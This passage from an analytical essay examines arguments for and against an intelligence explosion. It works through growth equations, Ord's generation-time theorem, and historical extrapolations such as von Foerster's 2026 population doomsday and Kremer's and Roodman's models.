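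All four are reasons to expect growth to slow at some point, and Chalmers's weakened thesis allows for that. The argument depends on whether growth slows before or after superintelligence. Thorstad replies that even a slight decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles, but the result depends heavily on how slight the decline is. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 2% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.8%, 9.6% and so on), the process levels off at about 130 times its starting point. If each gain is 5% smaller instead, it levels off at about seven times. A hundredfold rise in intelligence is therefore possible at the first rate of decline but not at the second, and neither Thorstad nor Chalmers has evidence precise enough to distinguish between the two rates.

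He is more convincing on the Turing example. A single comparison from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, can't show that large gains will continue through dozens of generations. Chalmers also shifts from intelligence to design ability, though plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Using design ability throughout doesn't fix the example, because the machines Turing designed arguably had no design ability at all, and nothing shows that the gap in design ability between him and an average person was small. That leaves the proportionality thesis with very little direct support, although Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case for it.

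Thorstad's conclusion has wavered. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of the 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the 2024 version. The milder word suits the arguments better. Yet Thorstad still writes in the body of the later paper that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, which is a much stronger claim than a lack of support can establish.

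### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) offers another route to the same conclusion. It sets out the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. An explosion needs optimisation power to stay high and recalcitrance to stay low.

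Bostrom supposes that once the AI does most of the design work, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change is then proportional to intelligence, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster still, and one version of this case produces Bostrom's curve that reaches infinity in 18 months. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate. The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance is close to a definition of the rate of change, so the forecast depends on how recalcitrance changes.

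Thorstad considers Bostrom's five reasons for expecting the difficulty of improving machine intelligence to stay low. He finds three of them plausible but modest: engineers could quickly tidy up the first simulated brain, feed a system more data, or give it more hardware. A machine might absorb the whole Library of Congress, for example, but humanity already has that library and has made only limited progress with it. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might suffice, and that a system might start improving itself rapidly once its general reasoning passed some level. Thorstad regards these as the hypothesis restated as a hope, and it's hard to disagree, since Bostrom (as Thorstad reports him) gives no evidence that either will happen.

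In his historical argument, Bostrom supposes that AI systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with progress in chips and software, under a constant amount of human effort. Each doubling adds more units of capacity than the last, so the same effort must have produced more and more units, which means that recalcitrance fell. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that keeping chips on their doubling schedule took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

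That conclusion doesn't follow for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. The number of transistors added each year grew by the same factor while research effort grew 18-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. The effort per doubling rose 18-fold, but Bostrom's definition concerns effort per unit of improvement. On those figures, an AI whose design effort kept pace with its own capacity would still grow faster than exponentially.

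Thorstad therefore needs his other objection, that intelligence grows far more slowly than the number of transistors. If intelligence goes up by one unit each time that number doubles, the effort per unit did rise 18-fold. Whether history shows recalcitrance rising or falling depends on the scale for intelligence, and neither author has an independent way to choose one. The record of chip-making therefore can't establish either Bostrom's explosion or Thorstad's slowdown.

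### Replies to Thorstad

One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum *Summary* of the paper argued that harder problems don't by themselves prevent acceleration, because AI systems' research output might grow faster than the difficulty does. If each improvement takes 50% more work than the last but doubles the workforce, each takes three quarters as long as the one before. This is a sound reply to anyone who treats "ideas get harder to find" as decisive. It also doesn't require a measure of intelligence, because it depends only on the amount of research labour and the work each improvement takes. But it shows only that acceleration is possible, since the 50% is an invented number.

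The same commenter doubted that the claim is extraordinary. Some economists think the world economy has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. If they are right, more such growth would hardly be surprising. Their reading of history has its own problems, but the disagreement shows that Thorstad's burden of proof depends on what one considers normal.

The fullest response is *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version has much better support, faces weaker objections and is nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend strong growth with data on progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model.

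One assumption in that model is that doubling the effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers, who then work as human researchers do. A forum reader objected that five copies of a chatbot don't produce ideas five times as good. The co-author replied that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel. If a laboratory could duplicate Ava, a gifted engineer, the copies might well contribute more than the same number of new employees, because each round of hiring draws on weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all of Ava's blind spots. Both have a point. Copying solves the shortage of talent but may leave too little disagreement, and how much that would hurt research has to be measured because thought experiments can't settle it.

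The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position. The speaker considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but thinks AI systems that improve themselves could still quickly change in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's objections are much weaker against this more modest claim. He says himself that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

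The remaining dispute is largely about the word "sustained". Another commenter under the *Summary* asked why the growth has to last, when a few days of it might be enough. A reply defending the paper compared accelerating growth that soon stops to the growth of the human population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. A few sudden leaps might still produce such a break, but Good's loop would then play no part in the explanation. The commenter replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents in the world or in control of their own fate. A short explosion that started close to the human level could be enough for that, but reaching the gap in Chalmers's mouse comparison would require an explosion that lasted through many more generations of machines.

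## Choosing a growth equation and seeing what it implies

Whether a feedback loop accelerates, keeps a steady pace or fades depends on how much each gain in ability speeds up the work on the next. Modellers express this as a growth equation, usually

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here *A* is some measure of AI ability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising at a given moment, *k* sets the general pace, and the exponent *p* is the strength of the feedback. If *p* is 0, ability has no effect on the speed of research. If *p* is 1, doubling ability doubles the speed, and if *p* is 2, doubling ability quadruples it.

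### What the exponent does

The effect of *p* is easiest to see by following the doublings. After each doubling, *A* has twice as far to go to the next one, but it moves 2^p times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With *p* at 1/2, each wait is about 41% longer than the last. With *p* at 1, all the waits are equal, which is exponential growth. With any *p* above 1, each wait is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. Such waits add up to a finite total, like the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, so *A* goes to infinity at a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date follows from the starting level A₀:

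blow-up time = A₀^(1−p) / (k × (p − 1))

If *k* = 0.1 a year and the starting level is 1, growth begins at 10% a year whatever *p* is. For *p* = 2 the formula gives 1/(0.1 × 1) = 10 years, and for *p* = 1.1 it gives 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100 years.

| *p* | Years to double | Years to 1,000-fold | Years to 1,000,000-fold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9,990 | about 10 million | never |
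| 0.5 | 8.3 | 612 | 19,980 | never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 69 | 138 | never |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.99 | 9.99999 | 10 |

The last two rows both describe hyperbolic growth, but they would be very different to live through. All growth beyond the thousandfold mark happens in the final four days if *p* = 2, and over the final half-century if *p* = 1.1.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity, and then found that any exponent above 1 is enough. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that lowering the exponent toward 1 delays the singularity but never prevents it. Jafari and colleagues turn the formula into a bound. If real growth is always at least as fast as kA^p for some *p* above 1, ability becomes infinite no later than the date the formula gives. This condition is demanding because the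 feedback has to stay that strong at every level of ability, including levels far above any that exist.

The value of *p* also depends on the scale. Measuring the same progress by the square of *A* changes an exponent of 2 to 1.5 and an exponent of 1.1 to 1.05. Estimates of *p* from different measures are therefore not comparable, although raising the measure to a positive power never moves *p* from one side of 1 to the other.

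### Where the exponent comes from

Nobody observes *p* directly, so modellers build it from assumptions about research. Ord traces the recent models to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In Jones's equation, *A* is technology in general, *L* is the number of researchers, and the constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the output. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and measures how much harder ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, this equation can't produce even exponential growth.

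The result changes if the researchers are AI systems and *A* is their algorithmic efficiency. Then *L* = *C* × *A*, the formula for AI labour given earlier, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, this is the standard equation with *p* = 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β. To take invented numbers, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 give *p* = 1.3 and a singularity, while swapping them gives *p* = 0.7 and a slowdown. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*: if research effort grows steadily, each doubling of cumulative effort brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. An *r* above 1 and a *p* above 1 are therefore the same condition in this model. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent itself.)

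Some economists reject explosive equations on principle. Sandberg quotes a paper in which a model of knowledge is acceptable only if knowledge neither starts from zero nor becomes infinite at a finite date. The first condition rules out exponents below 1 and the second rules out exponents above 1, so only exact exponential growth remains. Sandberg objects that an abstract model doesn't have to hold for all time. The curve for *p* = 1.1 could still fit the first fifty years even though it reaches infinity in year 100.

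### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out an early model of this kind. Ord reduces it to a simple series. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making chips faster, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

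Each wait is half the one before, which is the case *p* = 2.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a fuller version with money in it. He assumed that the price of computing power halved every four years under the existing community of computer scientists, and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of that community, human and artificial together. Let *c* be its size, with 1 for the humans alone, *x* the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on AI:

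dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733 × c

The number 0.1733 is ln 2 divided by four years. Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = R + 0.0866 × (c² − 1), and the c² term produces a singularity for any positive *R*. At starting prices, spending at *R* = 1 would buy AI equal to the whole human community in a year. Solomonoff calculated that *c* would reach infinity after 4.62 years at *R* = 1, 11.11 years at *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years at *R* = 0.01. (Solving the equation again gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop rather than from spending.

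Solomonoff's own forecast used the middle case. He guessed that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a brain, would cost $100 million about forty years later, and imagined spending $10 million a year on them. He remarked that infinity was "a bit high" and expected growth of at least a hundredfold. Under his equation, the community is only ten times its original size after nearly ten years and passes a hundredfold about six weeks before the date when it becomes infinite, so his forecast requires the equation to hold almost until that date. He thought the weak point was the falling price of computing, which had depended on a series of new technologies from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

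Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, compared research with and without machines. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge *W* multiplies computer speed *V* by a constant factor, so that *V* = e^W. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as it did historically. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, and speed goes to infinity. In what he considered the most realistic case, people keep working at their steady pace while computers add more and more:

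dW/dt = 1 + V

This curve looks like the human-only exponential for a long time and then goes to infinity too.

Moravec considered *V* = e^W too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them. He was surprised again when weaker links between knowledge and speed still produced a singularity. It occurred when speed grew as e to the square root or the fourth root of *W*, and even when speed grew only as *W*². It disappeared when speed grew in proportion to knowledge.

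Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a message to a mailing list, quotes Hal Finney's objection to the other half of the model. Finney, who had presented similar mathematics, doubted that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. These doubts are reasonable, but mild diminishing returns wouldn't remove the singularity. If knowledge grew only with the square root of computer speed, and the rest of the machine-only model stayed the same, speed would follow dV/dt = V^1.5 and still go to infinity. To prevent that, returns would have to diminish much more steeply, or the link from knowledge to speed would have to weaken as well.

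### Bostrom's curve

Bostrom's 18-month curve comes from the same kind of mixture. He supposed that outside effort of a constant size *c* had been doubling a system's capacity *I* every 18 months, and that the system then became able to contribute effort equal to its own capacity. The growth rate is proportional to the total effort:

dI/dt = k × I × (c + I)

The clock starts at the crossover, where *I* = *c* and the system contributes as much as everyone else. Total effort has then doubled, so at that moment capacity is growing at a rate that would double it in nine months. The rate keeps rising in the meantime, which brings the doubling forward. Solving the equation gives

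I / (c + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

with *t* in months. Capacity has doubled when the left side is 2/3, at 7.5 months. The left side can approach 1 but never reach it while *I* is finite, and the right side reaches 1 at 18 months, which is the singularity.

These dates match Bostrom's, except for one rounding difference. He says capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, a figure Thorstad repeats, but the equation gives 17.97 months. At 17.9 months, capacity has grown only about 260-fold. Capacity becomes infinite about nineteen hours after the thousandfold mark.

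Written in terms of computer speed, Moravec's mixed case is dV/dt = V × (1 + V), which is Bostrom's equation in other units. In both, the singularity comes one doubling time, measured at human speed, after the machines match the people. The two models are not independent evidence for a singularity because they rest on the same assumption about how fast improvement responds to effort.

Bostrom offered the curve only as an illustration and expected it to fail near physical limits, if not sooner. He assumed that recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, falls as 1/*I*. A slower fall, such as 1/√*I*, would still give a singularity, because the exponent would be 1.5 once the system did most of the work of improving itself. If recalcitrance instead rose as √*I*, the exponent would be 0.5 and there would be no singularity.

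### Growing faster than exponentially without a singularity

The power-law equation could mislead a forecaster because any growth it describes that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Such growth therefore appears to imply a singularity, but Ord shows that this results from the choice of equation.

He replaces kA^p with a general function f(A), the speed of progress at each level of ability. Climbing a small distance dA at speed f(A) takes a time of dA/f(A), in the same way that driving a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed. The time to infinity is the sum of all these short times:

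blow-up time = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The equation produces a singularity if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, and if f(A) stays above zero so that progress never stops. For f(A) = kA², the integral is 1/(kA₀), which is 10 years for the numbers used earlier. For f(A) = kA, the integral is a logarithm, which grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

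The equation f(A) = A × log(A) lies between the two. Its relative growth rate, log(A), increases without limit, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/f(A) is log(log(A)), which also grows without limit, though extremely slowly. *A* therefore grows doubly exponentially, in the form e^(e^t), and never reaches a singularity. Moravec had found nearly the same case with *x* × (1 + log *x*) and noticed that squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again.

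Doubly exponential growth can be far more dramatic than growth with a singularity. With the same starting level and 10% initial growth as in the table above, Moravec's equation reaches a thousandfold increase in 21 years and a millionfold increase in 27, while the curve for *p* = 1.1 takes 50 and 75 years. The hyperbolic curve eventually overtakes it, because it becomes infinite in year 100, but by the time it does, both have reached a number with more than nine thousand digits.

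Ord suggests that real research might follow such an equation if *A* counts the AI researchers and each of them becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, perhaps because they learn a little from each other. Kurzweil argued similarly in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. According to Sandberg, he reasoned that doubling the number of users doesn't double the internet's value to each of them, so its total value grows as *n* log *n*. Kurzweil also preferred this form because it avoids infinite knowledge in finite time, but that is a weaker argument, since nobody expects the equation to hold for ever. Ord admits that the zone is narrow and that slightly harder ideas would push growth out of it. He would treat it as a footnote if it weren't for the time each loop takes.

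### Loops that take time

In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back at once. In practice, someone has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next. Ord compares this with a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl grows in steps. These steps are too short to hear, and a smooth equation describes them well enough. But a loop in AI research might take months or years.

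Suppose that *A* rises by A² each time round the loop. Starting from 1, it goes to

1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

and so on. If a loop takes a year, the smooth equation dA/dt = A² puts infinity at the end of the first year, when the stepped process has only reached 2. The steps soon become enormous, but each one adds a finite amount, and only finitely many fit before any given date. So there is no singularity, and a faster-growing function wouldn't create one. The same holds if loops get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

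Ord takes the term "generation time", for the length of a loop, from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time itself keeps falling, infinitely many loops may fit into a finite period. This leads to his theorem. A process of this kind has a singularity exactly when two conditions both hold:

- **Loop times:** the lengths of all the loops add up to a finite total.
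- **Gains:** the gains from all the loops add up to an infinite total.

If the loop times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't make *A* infinite. If the gains have a finite total, *A* can't grow by more than that total. If the times have a finite total and the gains an infinite one, infinitely many loops finish before a certain date, and *A* passes every level by then.

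Large gains per loop can't produce a singularity if the loops don't speed up fast enough. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^A. The times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the second, the *n*th loop takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. These times add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity.

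Starting from 1, the process without a singularity reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. After fifty years, the process with a singularity has gone round its loop about 4 × 10^29 times and has gained 69 units. The theorem correctly classifies the processes by their behavior at infinity, but people worried about an explosion would not find the one with a singularity more alarming.

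The theorem is also easy to misapply, because doubling time can shrink without any change in generation time, the time each loop takes. If each loop in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42 takes a year, the average doubling time falls from twelve months in the first loop to about four in the third, and it keeps falling towards zero while the generation time stays at one year. Falling doubling times show that growth is super-exponential, but a singularity also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

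Solomonoff's model passes this test because faster chips speed up the researchers who design the next chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a software version. It treats the months needed to train each new system as a major obstacle, but notes that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. If AI systems keep finding such improvements, each run could be shorter than the last.

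Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could shrink toward zero without reaching some minimum length. Some loops are very short, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around it in seconds, but each of these covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and he expects its gains to run out if nothing else changes. Other loops take months, like designing a better training process, or decades, like replacing the current method of printing chips. If he is right about the minimum, super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal case.

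The argument does not usefully limit speed by itself, because speed depends on how long the shortest useful loop takes, and the argument only requires that this time be more than zero. A minimum of one second would rule out infinity just as surely as a minimum of one year, but the sequence that starts 1, 2, 6, 42 would still pass three million in five seconds.

### Four phases

A minimum generation time changes the shape of the curve. If every loop multiplies *A* by the same factor and the loops stop getting shorter, growth settles into an ordinary exponential. Ord describes an explosion of this kind in four phases:

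1. People do all the research, and *A* grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the loops get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
4. *A* approaches a ceiling and levels off.

An invented example shows the effect of a minimum loop time. Suppose each loop doubles *A*, the first takes twelve months, and each later loop is 10% shorter than the one before. Without a minimum, the loop times add up to 120 months, so there is a singularity after ten years. If no loop can take less than a month, the process follows the original curve for 24 loops, until month 110, by which time *A* has grown about 17 million-fold. From then on, *A* doubles once a month. In month 120, when the original model goes to infinity, *A* is about 8.6 billion times its starting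 level.

The hyperbolic model would be very accurate for nine years and then become wrong within months. Its defenders usually describe it this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts a similar pattern for hyperbolic growth in real systems, where frictions and limits lower growth rates well before the singularity and produce an S-shaped curve. In Ord's account, however, the acceleration can end long before *A* comes near a ceiling.

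His phases depend on each loop multiplying *A* by a constant factor, which he finds plausible but doesn't prove. If each loop only added a constant amount, growth in the third phase would be linear. If the factor kept rising, growth could remain super-exponential at a fixed generation time, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42.

Whether these phases count as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. None of Ord's phases is an intelligence explosion in the paper's sense, though the second is one under the usual, wider definition.

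### What a stretch of data can show

Suppose an AI company reports that some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord points out that these figures don't establish that growth is hyperbolic and a singularity is coming, though someone who knew only the power-law equation would conclude that they do. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, *A* grows 310-fold in a year and about 81 million-fold in two, but it never becomes infinite, because each month multiplies it by a finite number. Ord's continuous counterpart, e^(0.05t²), grows even faster and is also finite at every date. The same three figures are also consistent with a rate that stays at 30% or one that falls back to 10%.

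More data of the same kind wouldn't settle whether the blow-up integral is finite, because that depends entirely on levels above the highest anyone has observed. The climb from the starting level to the highest observed one always takes a finite time. Loop times have the same limitation, since any finite list of them has a finite total. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating *p* from how quickly the speed of progress rises with its level, as a test for runaway growth. The estimate is useful over the range it covers, but using it to predict a singularity requires assuming that the exponent stays the same at all higher levels.

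Measurement error makes predictions even less reliable when *p* is near the threshold. In the table above, growth never reaches a singularity when *p* = 1 and reaches one in 100 years when *p* = 1.1, but the first doubling takes 6.9 years in one case and 6.7 in the other. Over that doubling, the annual growth rate for *p* = 1.1 rises only from 10% to 10.7%. AI benchmarks are far too imprecise to detect such a difference.

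Moravec's mixed case shows how late evidence of a singularity can appear. If computer speed doubles every two years under human research, his curve is still within 1% of an exponential fourteen years before the singularity. It is about 14% above the exponential six years before, and 55% above it three years before. An observer could find that an exponential fit the data very well for decades and still be wrong about what came next. An observer could just as easily see accelerating growth and wrongly expect a singularity, because the growth may be in Ord's second phase and about to settle down.

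Ord still treats the exponent as limited evidence, for an explosion if it is above 1 over some range and against one if it is below 1. He recommends also looking at whether the exponent is changing and at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall, and he suggests that regulators could require leading companies to report their generation times. That seems a sensible priority, because generation time is measured in days or months and doesn't depend on anyone's scale for intelligence.

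### Reaching a hundredfold pace

An explosion could still be harmful. Exponential growth can reach the threshold set earlier for a break in history, which was a pace of 100 years of human-only progress per calendar year. If human research alone would raise *A* by a steady percentage each year, a pace of 100 means the same exponential growth, 100 times as fast, as in Ord's third phase. Growth only has to be super-exponential until the pace is high enough, and that pace then has to last long enough to transform the rest of science.

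The minimum generation time still matters. If each loop multiplies ability by the same factor, progress can become a hundred times faster only if loops become a hundred times shorter. A loop that now takes a year would have to take less than four days. In the invented example, where loops never take less than a month, the pace would level off at twelve times its starting value. To reach 100 times with monthly loops, each new generation would have to multiply ability about 320-fold instead of doubling it.

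## Checking forecasts that extend historical trends

A few years of accelerating progress cannot show whether a singularity is ahead, so some forecasters have fitted curves to centuries or even billions of years of history. The best-known of these forecasts was for 13 November 2026, which has passed.

### The population doomsday of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a single equation to the number of people on Earth. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and left out any that seemed to be copies of one another. In most species, they reasoned, a larger population means more competition and slower growth. But people can communicate and join forces against nature, so their growth rate might rise with their numbers. They assumed that it rises as some power of the population and let the data determine the power. The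 best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The estimates typically differ from this curve by about 7%. Its growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling uses up about half of the remaining time. This is hyperbolic growth, with a feedback exponent *p* of about 2, and it reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

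The choice of 13 November was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the predicted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, according to Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026). TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that he did not believe the population would literally become infinite and was using the equation to argue for birth control. But von Foerster and colleagues took the trend seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

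The table compares the formula with counts for 1960 and 1990 from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and with United Nations figures for 2000 and 2020 from Our World in Data's *Population & Demography*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Count (billions) | Formula compared with count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
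| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |

For three decades there were more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The population fell below the prediction only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

The growth rate had started falling much earlier, after peaking at 2.3% a year in 1963, according to Our World in Data. It is now 0.9%. The formula requires average growth of 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. By Kremer's figures, the actual rates were 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. So the population was still "ahead of schedule" in 1987 only because of the lead it had built up earlier.

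The formula was bound to fail before its date. In 2020 it required population growth of 14% a year. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so even if nobody had died, each of them would have needed to have a baby more often than every second year. By the start of 2026, each would have needed to have more than four a year. Growth slowed decades before any such limit because people had smaller families. Births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that fertility probably fell below the level that keeps a population stable in 2026.

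Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

### Why population growth accelerated for so long

The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a mechanism. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves technology faster. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more people, who then had more ideas. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and population always grows until income falls back to subsistence level, then

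growth rate of technology = g × P

growth rate of population = g × P / (1 − α)

Here *P* is population, *g* is research productivity per person, and 1 − α is land's share of output, which Kremer puts at about a third on a generous estimate. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, which is nearly what von Foerster and colleagues found.

The equation for this loop still has a singularity with some diminishing returns. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the population's growth rate still rises with roughly the two-thirds power of its size.

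Kremer's data support the mechanism over long periods. Between 1500 and 1960, the population grew about sevenfold and its growth rate about eightfold. Over shorter periods the match is poor. For example, the 50 million people alive in 1000 BC were multiplying more than twice as fast as the 170 million alive in AD 1. Kremer's comparison of societies isolated from one another is better evidence, because it doesn't rely on a single upward trend. The societies that started with more people had faster technological change.

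Kremer acknowledged that his simple model doesn't account for the recent slowdown in population growth. If growth had kept rising in proportion to population after 1960, it would have been about 3% a year in the 1980s. In his fuller model, income can rise above subsistence when population can't keep up with technology. Once parents are rich enough to want fewer children, better technology no longer leads to more people, which ends the feedback between population and technology.

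### Did falling birth rates cancel the singularity?

On one popular reading of this history, the world economy was also heading for a singularity until about 1960, but falling birth rates prevented it. Economic growth depended on new ideas, which depended on more people, so when population growth stopped accelerating, economic growth did too. Machines replaced much human labour, but they couldn't produce new ideas. AI could restore the feedback loop by turning money into researchers. A company would buy chips, run AI researchers on them, and use the earnings from their discoveries to buy more chips, so its research workforce could grow without waiting for the human population to grow.

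The reading explains the population record well, but the economic record less well. According to Roodman, income per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820. Over the same period, American population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. If American income growth depended on a growing supply of American inventors, it should have slowed. If it depended on inventors everywhere, Kremer's simple equation implies that its rate should have roughly tripled by 1960, because world population did.

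The case that birth rates ended an economic singularity remains weak, because defending it can take two adjustments, and a theory with two such adjustments can fit almost any record. A defender can reply that a growing share of people work in research, which makes up for slower population growth, and that ideas have become harder to find, which offsets the larger number of researchers. Both replies are plausible.

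The claim about AI doesn't depend on that history. It requires AI systems that can do research, a way to buy more of them with the proceeds, and discoveries that come fast enough to fund the next round. Population history is useful mainly as an example of a feedback loop that ran for millennia and stopped when one part failed. It doesn't show that restoring that part would be enough.

Roodman makes the most careful modern case that the acceleration could resume. His model of world output since 10,000 BC includes random shocks, so it allows for an explosion without guaranteeing one. Fitted to the data, it gives a median explosion date of 2047 and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that no explosion ever occurs. That probability assumes that the equation holds at every future level of output, and Roodman says that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics. He suggests that output may still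 rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the system could collapse. He also argues that standard theory explains accelerating growth more easily than it explains two centuries of steady growth. In an article for Coefficient Giving, a research funder, he adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

The ancient data are weak evidence for any of these curves. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that even the economist Angus Maddison's series relies heavily on a 1978 population atlas for the years before 1500. DeLong (1998), a source of long-run output figures for later modellers, estimated early income per person partly from population growth, so an output curve that resembles the population curve is partly the same evidence counted twice. Most of Roodman's observations also fall between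 the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions, although only a fifth should if the model is right. The record is smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because much of it consists of estimates that fill gaps.

### Milestones from the Milky Way to the internet

Other forecasters have used lists of turning points. Kurzweil plotted 27 "canonical milestones" compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, and showed that the gaps between them kept shrinking. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list of 20 "biospheric revolutions". Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted each gap into a rate, by dividing one by the number of years to the next milestone, and fitted a curve to each list:

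Kurzweil's list: rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Panov's list: rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

The fitted exponents are 1.003 and 1.01, which Korotayev rounds to 1. Both curves account for more than 99.8% of the variation. Modis and Panov worked independently and used no common sources, yet their dates are two years apart, and Panov's matches von Foerster's. Korotayev had many complaints about how they chose and dated their milestones, but this agreement persuaded him that the pattern was real.

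Hindsight could produce the same agreement. People know recent history in more detail, so they tend to pick more milestones from it. Suppose someone lists events 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, each half as old as the one before. The gap after each event is half its age, so the rate is 2 divided by the age:

rate = 2 / (today − t)

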